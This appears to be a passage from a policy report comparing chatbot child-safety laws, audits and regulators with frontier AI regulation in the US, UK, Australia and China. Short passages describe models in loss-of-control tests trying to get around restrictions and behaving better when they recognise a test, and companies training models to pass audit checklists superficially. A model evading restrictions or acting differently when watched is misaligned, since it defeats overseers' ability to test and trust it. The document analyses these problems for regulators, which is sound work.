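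Individual suits over chatbots may also be too small to influence a company the size of OpenAI. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* put OpenAI's value at $500 billion and called an occasional wrongful-death suit "a mere nuisance" for it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around both problems in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company caused a small harm through conduct that could have led to an uninsurable disaster, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The small harm would have to be related to the possible disaster. A teenager's suicide would rarely qualify, because it is little evidence of whether the same model could help make a pathogen.

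### A duty to test before anyone is hurt

These difficulties mostly concern compensation after a disaster. A statute can instead require a company to look for dangers and reduce them, and an agency can enforce that even if no one has been harmed yet. Britain already does this for children online, and SB 1119 will require risk assessments before a chatbot's release. This is the best reason to think that a duty developed for child safety could carry over to frontier models.

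The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill by three consumer and child-advocacy groups, goes further than SB 1119. It would make companies assess their chatbots every month for risks to users of any age and mitigate those risks under rules set by the attorney general or another official. A company would be liable for a user's injuries even if it had taken all reasonable care, a stricter standard than negligence. But the assessments concern harm to users, and the strict liability covers only injured users. It would not cover, for example, someone who caught a pathogen that another person had made with a chatbot's help. Legislators who wanted the bill to cover catastrophic risk would have to add harm to third parties.

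An agency would also need to judge whether a company had done enough. For child safety, it can study past conversations and check whether a safeguard reduces harm. For a catastrophe that has never happened, it has to rely on experiments, expert judgment and near misses, and companies will dispute all three. California's legislature weakened SB 1047 on this point in August 2024, before the veto. Under the amended bill, financial penalties would generally have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although the attorney general could still have asked a court to order a developer to comply.

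### Which rulings a frontier plaintiff could cite

Conway's rulings on speech and product design did not depend on Setzer's age, and most of the claims against OpenAI do not depend on the user's age either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that only two of the eight suits in the original request for coordination involve minors, and that the dead include a 48-year-old man. If the adults' claims succeed, a plaintiff in a frontier AI case could cite them for the principle that a developer must design a general-purpose model with reasonable care.

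But the distinction between design and ideas would be hard to apply in a weapons case. The plaintiff would call the missing safeguard a design defect, and the developer would reply that the harm came from information. The First Amendment doesn't protect every instruction for committing a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers. A frontier developer would not concede that it intended to help anyone commit a crime. The speech defense would matter much less if a model broke into a computer network on its own, because the harm would come from the model's actions.

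The claims against Google in *Garcia* could also be useful because they rested partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app, as a frontier developer does when it supplies models for other companies' products. But the claims survived only a motion to dismiss, and the case settled before the plaintiff had to prove the theory.

Other parts of the child-safety cases would not carry over. A company that knows a user is 14 has reason to expect that he may trust a chatbot too much, so a jury may demand more care. KOSA's duty protects only minors. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill on liability for AI products, would cover harm to adults too, but Public Knowledge notes that only users under 18 would benefit from its presumption that a risk is not obvious. Even the Tumbler Ridge suits, whose victims were strangers to OpenAI, depend partly on a user's age. According to Infobae,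 Corley's order identified as a central issue how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems. If the plaintiffs win on that ground, a frontier developer could argue that the ruling does not apply to an adult who asks its model for help with a weapon.

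## Independent audits in child-safety law and in frontier law

Courts usually take years after someone is hurt to decide whether a company took reasonable care. An independent audit, in which a body outside the company's control checks its compliance or the safety of its system, can happen before anyone is hurt. Legislators have put audits into both child-safety and frontier laws, so audits are a good test of whether a tool made for one kind of law can work in the other.

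### How California dropped a child-safety audit and brought it back

AB 1064, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's 2025 bill, originally required a safety audit and covered other AI products besides chatbots. The state Senate then narrowed it to companion chatbots. According to *Governor's Veto* (2025), the California Legislature's analysis of the vetoed bill, the amendments removed provisions and applications that opponents had objected to. The bill's supporters said it was narrowed because the state was short of money and Bauer-Kahan had agreed to concentrate on the most urgent harms.

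The narrowed bill still required a companion chatbot for children to be "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. That is hard to say about any language model, and without an audit the bill gave companies no obvious way to prove it. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a general-purpose model could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18, and Newsom made much the same objection when he vetoed the bill. An audit with defined tests might have made the standard more workable, though it would also have given the industry another provision to oppose.

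The audit requirement returned the next year in SB 1119, the bill that became Adam's Law. The *Parents Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), a ballot measure from OpenAI and Common Sense Media, also included independent audits with reports to the state. The March 2026 version of SB 1119, described in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), would have required operators to have an audit every year and send the full report to the attorney general. The attorney general would have written rules on who could be an auditor, published yearly findings, and given researchers access to anonymized audit data. The final law requires an audit every two years and has none of those other features. But SB 243, the chatbot law that Newsom had preferred to AB 1064, required no audit, so California did tighten its child-safety rules.

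### The audit in Adam's Law

The enacted text, as reproduced by GovBuddy, requires an operator to have its first child-safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a companion chatbot, whichever is later, and another every two years. The operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children, which gives the operator a reason not to find an increase.

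Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A fiscal analysis by the California Legislature cited an estimate that more than 100 companion chatbot apps are in use worldwide, and the exemption probably covers most of them. The auditors' first clients will therefore be large technology companies, several of which also develop frontier models.

The auditor can see all the documents it reasonably needs, though the operator may require it to read them on site and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must describe the operator's policies, internal controls and safeguards, including any tests of whether the safeguards work, and any material departures from the law. The operator must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days of receiving the report, and has 90 days to post a "high-level summary" online. The attorney general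 can demand the full report only "for cause", and even then the operator may redact trade secrets. If the attorney general has no prior reason to suspect a company, evidence of a problem in the full report may therefore never reach the attorney general's office.

Families can sue over some violations of Adam's Law, but not over a missing or careless audit. Prosecutors can seek the law's per-child penalties for either failure, though a court would have to work out how many children a missing audit affects.

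Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section. The first sets rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second does neither, and applies if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405 on September 9, 2026, and California statutes normally take effect the following January 1, so the second version should apply. But AB 1405 doesn't ban unregistered auditors until January 1, 2029, the deadline for the first audits. Unless the state opens its register early, an operator audited in 2028 may be able to use an auditor bound by neither the first version's detailed rules nor AB 1405's. Adam's Law would still require the auditor to be an "independent third-party", but it doesn't explain what that means.

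### Audits of frontier developers in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Neither California's nor New York's frontier law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably needed, which Wilson Sonsini says include unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

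Law firms disagree somewhat about what the auditor checks. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, while DLA Piper (2026) ties the audit to the section on safety frameworks. On either reading, the audit depends heavily on a framework the developer wrote, so a developer that promised little and kept its promises could get a clean report. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied", which leaves room for lapses.

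Cooley (2026) compares Illinois's audit requirement to audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design. The similarity doesn't show that Illinois copied the idea from content regulation. Frontier legislation had its own source in SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits from 2026. California's legislature passed that bill in August 2024, before AB 1064 existed.

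The dates also make it hard to argue that the chatbot law led to the frontier audit requirement. Illinois enacted its audit requirement for frontier developers in July 2026, two months before California enacted Adam's Law, which covers chatbots. Illinois's audits also start a year before California's first deadline. Auditors will probably do their first compulsory AI safety work on frontier developers, and what they learn may help them audit chatbots.

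### California's rules for auditors

The day before he signed Adam's Law, Newsom signed two laws on auditors that apply to more than child safety. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. A registered auditor may not audit a company if a financial or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. It also may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred the auditor from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

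Bauer-Kahan wrote both AB 1405 and AB 1064. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that she argued the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework" and mentioned critical infrastructure as well as communities. Her work is some evidence that interest in child safety and in broader AI safety can go together, though she worked on both bills in the same session.

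SB 813 requires the same agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), auditors that apply for designation must state which metrics and methods they propose to use. They may charge the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. No company has to hire a designated auditor. The January 2026 version of the bill would have set up a dedicated state commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

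| | Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Illinois SB 315 | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | First audit by 2029 or before first release, if later; then every two years and before riskier modifications | Every year from 2028, or from 90 days after a developer qualifies, if later | Someone offers or conducts a covered audit from 2029 | An auditor applies for designation |
| Auditor's independence | Detailed rules left to AB 1405 | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No ties that would impair objectivity | No control by the client and no fee tied to the result |
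| Standard applied | The law's duties to children | The law's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Rules on the auditor's conduct | Official criteria for auditors, who propose their own metrics |
| Publication | High-level summary within 90 days | High-level summary within 30 days | Public register of auditors | Criteria online; auditors report to the legislature |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child | Civil penalties | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Suspension or loss of designation |

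Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* is the source for the Illinois rules on financial interests and publication.

### Permission before release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, a model bill from July 2026, would go much further. It would require any conversational AI system that minors can use to pass an evaluation before release, conducted by an outside body that the state assigns. The evaluation would cover mental health, data practices, age-appropriate design, and financial and sexual exploitation. The state attorney general, a designated agency and private plaintiffs could all enforce the law. Megan Garcia, who sued Character Technologies over her son's death, has endorsed the bill.

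Adam's Law also sometimes requires an audit before release, but the operator can release the chatbot even if it does badly. Prosecutors could then pursue any violations. Under the model bill, a system that failed its evaluation would stay off the market until the company fixed it or persuaded the evaluator that it was safe.

A state that enacted such a rule would set a stronger precedent for frontier regulation than Adam's Law does, because its legislature would have accepted that a company needs outside approval to release an AI system. No state's frontier law requires that. Even SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models let the developer make the first judgment. The timing of an audit also matters more for catastrophic risk. An audit that finds a fault in a chatbot's response to suicidal users can protect the next child, but one that finds missing weapons safeguards after an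 attack is much less useful, especially if the company has published the model for anyone to download and can't take it back.

The approval of new drugs is a closer precedent for independent audits than car seats, which Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media used as his comparison. American manufacturers certify their own seats, and the government tests samples.

However, a release requirement would be easier to challenge in court. If judges decide that a chatbot's output is speech, companies will call the evaluation a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone speaks. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Like the chatbot laws, the model bill would also miss risks from models that developers use only internally.

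### Testing for self-harm and testing for weapons

Much of what an audit system needs does not depend on the subject of the law. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, whatever the law is about. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) described AB 1405 as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. If California added audits to SB 53, it would already have a register of auditors, rules on conflicts of interest and a place to report misconduct. The report layout and the contract terms for access to confidential documents could also carry over. Adam's Law lets a company reuse an audit made for another law if the scope is substantially similar.

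The tests have much less in common. To test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, an auditor can write thousands of conversations, run them and have clinicians grade the answers. If 3,000 varied conversations produce no failures, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate in conversations of that kind is below 1 in 1,000. A million such conversations could still include up to 1,000 failures, but the auditor would have a useful estimate and could check it against real records.

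For weapons, the auditor needs to know whether a model helps someone carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't. One way to test this is to give people related but harmless laboratory tasks, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. This requires biologists, money and secrecy, and the harmless task may differ from the dangerous one in important ways. Counting how often the model refuses dangerous requests is cheaper but less informative, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a question and needs to succeed only once.

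To test for loss of control, an auditor might put a model in a simulated computer network and watch whether it tries to get around its restrictions, but a model that recognizes the test may behave better than it would in real use. A firm that is good at auditing chatbots for children would need an almost entirely new staff for this work. It would also need much better security, since a leak could expose dangerous biological information or the model itself.

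### When companies learn to pass

Even a well-staffed auditor may measure the wrong thing. If auditors judged a chatbot by how often it gave suicidal users a crisis line's number, a company could satisfy them by having it print the number whenever a user said something sad. Teenagers might soon ignore it. A frontier developer could similarly train its model to refuse a well-known list of weapons questions without blocking other ways to get the same information. Adam's Law partly guards against this by calling for evidence that safeguards work, but the auditor's main task is to say whether the operator has adequate policies and follows them.

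Letting companies choose their auditors makes the problem worse, because an auditor that asks for expensive new tests may lose the client to one that accepts a checklist. California bans fees that depend on the audit's result only for auditors designated under SB 813, at least in the version of Adam's Law that should apply. Even with such a ban, a company could still choose a lenient auditor.

There is good evidence from pollution control that this matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was really higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories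 cut their pollution. This supports the Future of Life Institute's preference for evaluators assigned by the state, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than a model's ability to help with a weapon, and spot checks would be harder to design for AI.

Shallow audits could hold back frontier regulation if legislators took a clean report as proof that a company was safe. They could also affect lawsuits. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A jury would therefore hear that the company had passed, and the plaintiff would have to explain why the audit had missed the danger.

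## What enforcement agencies learn from content-harm work

An attorney general can do little with an audit report if nobody in the office can judge it. Agencies could develop that ability by enforcing narrow laws on deepfakes and chatbots, where the cases are manageable, before a frontier law arrives. How ready they would be depends on which part of their regulatory capacity the narrow laws had improved.

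Staff and legal experience are the easiest to reuse. An agency can quickly move an investigator from deepfakes to frontier models, and a lawyer who has sued OpenAI over ChatGPT will know how the company defends itself. With some changes, the agency can also use its complaint systems and filing forms for a second law. Powers to demand information are harder to reuse because a statute often limits them to its own subject. Technical skill is the hardest because testing a model for self-harm content has little in common with testing whether it can help someone build weapons.

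### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's most relevant work on chatbots did not depend on a harm-specific AI law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. Staff who read the answers will learn how several leading developers organize their testing. The FTC issued the orders under the FTC Act, which for more than a century has let it demand reports even from companies it doesn't suspect of breaking the law.

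The Take It Down Act gave the FTC new enforcement work. When the removal duty took effect on May 19, 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no process for receiving them. It had written to 15 large companies the week before, and it sent warning letters to a dozen websites a day later, according to Newsroom America. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* reports that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told platforms to give each request an identifying number so that the victim, the platform and the FTC would know they were discussing the same image. A violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

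A system for numbering and tracking complaints could be adapted to reports of AI incidents. But the main question in a typical removal case is whether the platform took the image down within 48 hours, which an official can often answer by comparing two times, without knowing anything about the model that made the image. The Act also provided no money for more staff, so the people who handle these complaints may have less time for other AI work.

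### State attorneys general

State attorneys general have gained more legal experience than the FTC, mostly by suing. In their largest case, 29 of them sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and misled the public about the risks. By the time Meta agreed to settle in August 2026, during the second week of a federal trial, 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia had joined the effort, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). Meta denied the allegations, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval.

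News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) put the maximum settlement payment at $17.1 billion, while Meta put it at about $18 billion. Meta says $5.3 billion of that depends on TikTok and YouTube agreeing to similar measures and payments. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the company must also hire an independent auditor with wide access to its information and the right to talk to the attorneys general. These terms are better than those in California's Adam's Law, which lets the state's attorney general demand a full audit report only for cause. If a judge approves the settlement, state lawyers will get practice supervising an auditor, which they would need if a frontier AI law like Illinois's gave them that job.

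The case was also good preparation for frontier enforcement because the states had to compare what Meta said about safety with what it knew. Enforcing SB 53 will similarly involve comparing a developer's published framework with its conduct.

Attorneys general have since turned to chatbots. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to demand better safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, after opening a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged role in the Florida State University shooting.

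On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that the company misled users about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Nearly all of their claims rely on general laws that predate chatbots. Nebraska is a partial exception because its complaint also cites the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. So although attorneys general are learning from content-harm cases, they would probably have learned most of it without any chatbot laws.

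In their suits, the states also ask courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. This demand has little to do with children. The states also cite cybersecurity incidents involving AI as evidence of poor risk management (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)). None of the eight states has a frontier AI law, so their attorneys general are asking judges for a restriction that no state legislature has enacted.

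This is some of the best evidence that work on child safety can lead officials to frontier risks. But a demand in a complaint is easy to make, and a judge may see little connection between misleading advertising and a ban on a kind of research. If a court granted the demand, someone would have to decide whether a model was aligned, and there is no accepted test for that. The states would also have to find out what OpenAI was building internally, which is very different from reading a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT.

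### Whether attorneys general have enough staff

A common objection to relying on attorneys general is that their offices are too small. The same consumer-protection lawyers may have to deal with car dealers, debt collectors and OpenAI, and the offices can't match the salaries AI companies pay engineers.

The Meta case suggests that it helps states to pool their work. Four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, represented the larger group at trial, so a small office could take part without running the case. The eight states suing OpenAI have given up some of this advantage by filing separately, although they can still share research. States often hire private law firms for large cases, which makes up for a shortage of staff, but some of the experience leaves with the firm.

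The settlement could pay for permanent staff. If Meta pays the $12.7 billion that doesn't depend on other companies over 10 years, and about 50 states and territories share it equally, each will get about $25 million a year. That would be enough for a respectable technical team. But NPR reports that some of the money will go to youth mental health, after-school programs and crisis services, and legislatures may spend the rest on other things.

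Even a well-funded office would be slow if it relied on lawsuits. The Meta case took about three years, and a frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### Ofcom's investigation of Grok

Britain's Ofcom has powers that American attorneys general mostly lack, because the Online Safety Act requires companies to assess risks before anyone sues. But the Act was written for websites, and it covers only some chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users interact only with the chatbot itself, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

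This gap mattered in January 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and shared them on the social network X. Ofcom could investigate X, where users share content, but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Ofcom opened its case on January 12. One of its questions was whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before adding or changing Grok's features, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026).

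Besides reading the company's documents, Ofcom ran what it called a behavioural audit of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026)). During the investigation, it found that some accounts with no age check could still see pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. A regulator of frontier models would similarly have to test a company's claims for itself.

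By October 2026, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision on whether X had broken the law. It got faster results by talking to the company. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) restricted the Grok app's ability to make images of real people in revealing clothes, although Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The company later blocked pornographic images and sexual conversations with companion characters for users in Britain. Ofcom may therefore have learned that a company under investigation for one product will often make concessions on another. But companies can withdraw voluntary concessions, and a frontier regulator without firm legal powers would have the same problem.

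Ofcom's record on information requests is mixed. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two requests, one for its risk assessment and one for its worldwide revenue. It added £100 a day for up to 60 days if 4chan still refused, according to BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* (2025). The total could reach £26,000, which would be too little to persuade a large AI developer to disclose information it wanted to keep secret. Ofcom can impose much larger fines and can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

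Ofcom's most transferable experience may come from its investigation, opened on October 6, 2026, into whether Meta failed to adequately assess the risks of Instagram's Instants feature before launching it. A frontier AI regulator would make similar judgments about whether companies had thought hard enough about new products before releasing them, though the risks are different.

### Australia's codes for AI companions

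Australia's eSafety Commissioner, an independent online safety regulator, has clearer authority over chatbots. Since March 9, 2026, industry codes have required services including ChatGPT and companion chatbots to keep pornography, extreme violence, and self-harm and eating-disorder content away from users under 18. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million. DIGI, an industry group, led the drafting of the AI code, which the commissioner then approved. Frontier laws also let companies write many of their own commitments, so experience in judging whether an industry draft is good enough would be useful there too.

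A week before the deadline, Reuters checked the 50 most popular text-based AI products. iTnews' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* reports that nine had introduced or announced age checks, 11 filtered content for everyone or planned to leave Australia, and 30 had taken no visible steps. Most of the large assistants were complying. The commissioner would therefore find most obvious violations among small companies, and pursuing them would teach her staff little about frontier developers. She also threatened to act against app stores and search engines that provide access to noncompliant services.

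The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, can also require companies to answer questions. Her 2026 report on Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI found that none had meaningful age checks and that most did not automatically refer users who discussed suicide to support services. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated moderators and did not test adequately for weaknesses or misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. Questions about staffing and testing for misuse would also be useful to ask a frontier developer, though evaluating the answers would take more expertise.

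On November 25, 2026, the Australian Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care law, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The lower house had amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy with children and encourage dependence (Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*). The regulator, which began with codes on specific content, will have a broader duty to enforce, but that duty still concerns online harm.

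### How China reused its algorithm registry

China has the strongest record of reusing a tool from one AI rule in the next. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that narrow rules built officials' skills and left behind "regulatory scaffolding" for later ones. His main example is the algorithm registry, a database run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator.

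| Rule | In force | What it did with the registry |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Created it |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Extended filing to AI-generated content and to companies providing technical support |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Applied the existing filing duty to public chatbots and similar services |

The first rule covered algorithms that choose what people see online. The Communist Party worried that news apps were weakening its control of information. If an algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider had to file a report within ten working days of starting the service. The report named the type of algorithm and its use, and included the provider's own security assessment. *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) cites the registry's user manual to show that officials also asked for the datasets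 used in training and whether the algorithm used biometric data. Officials published only a small part of this information.

The second rule came from concern about deepfakes. The technology company Tencent had promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term, and the CAC adopted it along with a broader definition that included AI-generated text. The rule repeated the filing requirement and added a separate filing for companies that supply the technology to others. Baidu, for instance, filed its ERNIE model once for its own app and once for the version it sells to businesses.

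ChatGPT appeared five days after officials signed the deep synthesis rule. The CAC decided it needed another rule and had a final text by July 2023. The new rule's filing article referred back to the procedure in the recommendation rule. Having that procedure ready may have saved time, though alarm about ChatGPT would have hurried the officials anyway.

Sheehan reports that officials then began withholding acceptance of filings until they were satisfied that a model was safe, which made registration work more like a license. A draft standard from October 2023 proposed specific tests, including one requiring acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, describes a second, much harder filing for generative models. Companies give officials test accounts before release and may have to retrain the model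 several times before it passes. By August 2024, 190 models had passed.

Bit Wise's account also slightly weakens the claim of reuse. The earlier rules supplied the legal basis and a familiar form, but officials built a new procedure for the demanding tests. The original filing still exists alongside it and is largely a formality. Lawyers disagree about how strict the system is. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local offices and don't need a license.

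The CAC's officials needed the practice, since ByteDance's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain algorithms to them at an early meeting. But it is unclear how much technical skill the CAC itself now has. It relies heavily on outside experts to write its rules, and some lawyers told Bit Wise that it pays other organizations to run the tests. One lawyer said it was struggling to keep up with the number of filings.

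China's pre-release tests of AI models mainly concern political and other forbidden content. Officials could add tests of whether models help users with weapons, since the process already gives them access before release. American and British regulators have no equivalent process. Even so, Sheehan doubted that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would keep its leading role once regulation moved from online content to subjects such as frontier research. Building on earlier rules is also easier in China, where one agency can draft a new rule within months and has little to fear from a free-speech lawsuit.

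### Which frontier tasks these agencies have practised

| Task for a frontier regulator | Closest practice | Agencies with that practice |
|---|---|---|
| Make a developer hand over information | Formal requests, filings and lawsuits | All five |
| Compare safety claims with what the company knew | The Meta case | Attorneys general |
| Judge a risk assessment made before release | X's assessment of Grok; Chinese security assessments | Ofcom, CAC |
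| Test a model directly | Audit of Grok; content tests before release | Ofcom, CAC |
| Supervise an independent auditor | Meta's auditor, if a judge approves the settlement | None yet |
| Respond to an urgent incident report | Complaints about images that platforms haven't removed | FTC, in part |
| Test for help with weapons or loss of control | None | None |
| Check the security of unreleased models | None | None |

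Enforcing American frontier laws mostly takes the skills in the first two rows, because these laws require developers to keep their own promises. State lawyers are reasonably well prepared for that, but they would be much less prepared to enforce a stricter law that set safety standards for the models themselves. More practice would be most valuable for that kind of law.

### Frontier expertise in separate bodies

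The people best able to test AI models for weapons risks or loss of control mostly work in parts of government outside the enforcement agencies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both test advanced models with developers' cooperation, but neither can fine a developer.

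The two governments announced these bodies, under earlier names, in November 2023, days after the Online Safety Act became law and 18 months before the Take It Down Act did. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that started with £100 million. Both governments hired experts on frontier models without waiting for their consumer or communications regulators to learn from work on deepfakes.

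An enforcement agency could borrow this expertise. Ofcom, for example, might ask the AI Security Institute to test a model and then use its own powers to act on the result. Ofcom would still need staff who knew what to ask for, and its experience with Grok should help with that. Developers might be less willing to cooperate with the institute if its findings could lead to a fine, but a legislature could solve this by making access compulsory.

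How a state divides the work among its agencies also affects whether frontier regulators learn from content-harm cases. In New York, the attorney general enforces the chatbot laws, while a new office in the Department of Financial Services has the power to write frontier rules. That office will learn from chatbot cases only if the two agencies work together or staff move between them. California's attorney general enforces both SB 53 and Adam's Law, so the same lawyers could work on both, though developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

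## Why AI companies support some narrow bills and oppose broader ones

AI companies work hard to influence which laws pass. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's first frontier bill. Two years later it supported SB 1119, the state's strictest law on chatbots and children. One explanation is that companies support child-safety laws as a small concession, hoping to avoid laws that would burden them more.

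### The concession model

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) formalizes this idea in environmental economics by modeling companies that cut pollution voluntarily to keep the government from regulating them. The working-paper version (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) describes a game with three stages. Companies first commit to a cut they can't reverse. Consumers then decide whether organizing is worth the cost, and if they organize, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Finally, the companies compete to sell their products. If the voluntary cut is large enough, consumers have too little to gain from organizing.

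This works only if consumers find it moderately difficult to organize. If it is very difficult, they will stay out of politics anyway, so the companies don't need to spend money to keep them out. If it is easy, keeping them out would cost the companies more than it is worth.

As evidence, Maxwell and his colleagues point to 17 toxic chemicals whose releases were unregulated. U.S. releases of these chemicals fell 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, and states with more conservation-group members per person tended to have lower releases. A threat of regulation could explain this. But companies also had to start disclosing their releases in 1987, and some may have reduced them out of embarrassment.

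A simpler calculation is enough for a company deciding whether to support a narrow AI law. Let C be what a frontier law would cost the company and k what the narrow law would cost it. Let p be the chance of a frontier law without the narrow law, and q the chance with it. Opposing the narrow law successfully leaves an expected cost of pC, while conceding costs k + qC. Conceding therefore pays if

k < (p − q)C.

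Suppose C is 100, p is 0.30 and k is 6. Without the narrow law, the company expects to lose 30. If the narrow law lowers the chance of a frontier law to 0.20, the company expects to lose 6 + 20 = 26, so conceding reduces its expected loss by 4. But if the narrow law builds a coalition and raises the chance to 0.35, the expected loss is 6 + 35 = 41, which is 11 more than without the narrow law. The company breaks even if the narrow law lowers the chance by six percentage points.

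A company that supports a narrow bill for this reason is betting that narrow laws will replace broader ones. Its support for a chatbot law is evidence that its lobbyists believe this, but they could be wrong.

The pollution model also fits AI imperfectly. A factory that cuts its emissions reduces the harm that consumers would have organized against, but a chatbot law barely reduces catastrophic risk. In the model, consumers who stay out of politics have not yet done the work of organizing. Parents' groups that have just won a chatbot law have already done much of it, which could make them harder to satisfy.

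Maxwell and colleagues found that when companies head off a political fight, consumers can be better off too, because they get cleaner air without paying to lobby for it. But the researchers assumed that consumers know what they are getting. Voters who believed that a chatbot law had dealt with catastrophic risk would give up a frontier law by mistake.

### Google and the state chatbot bills

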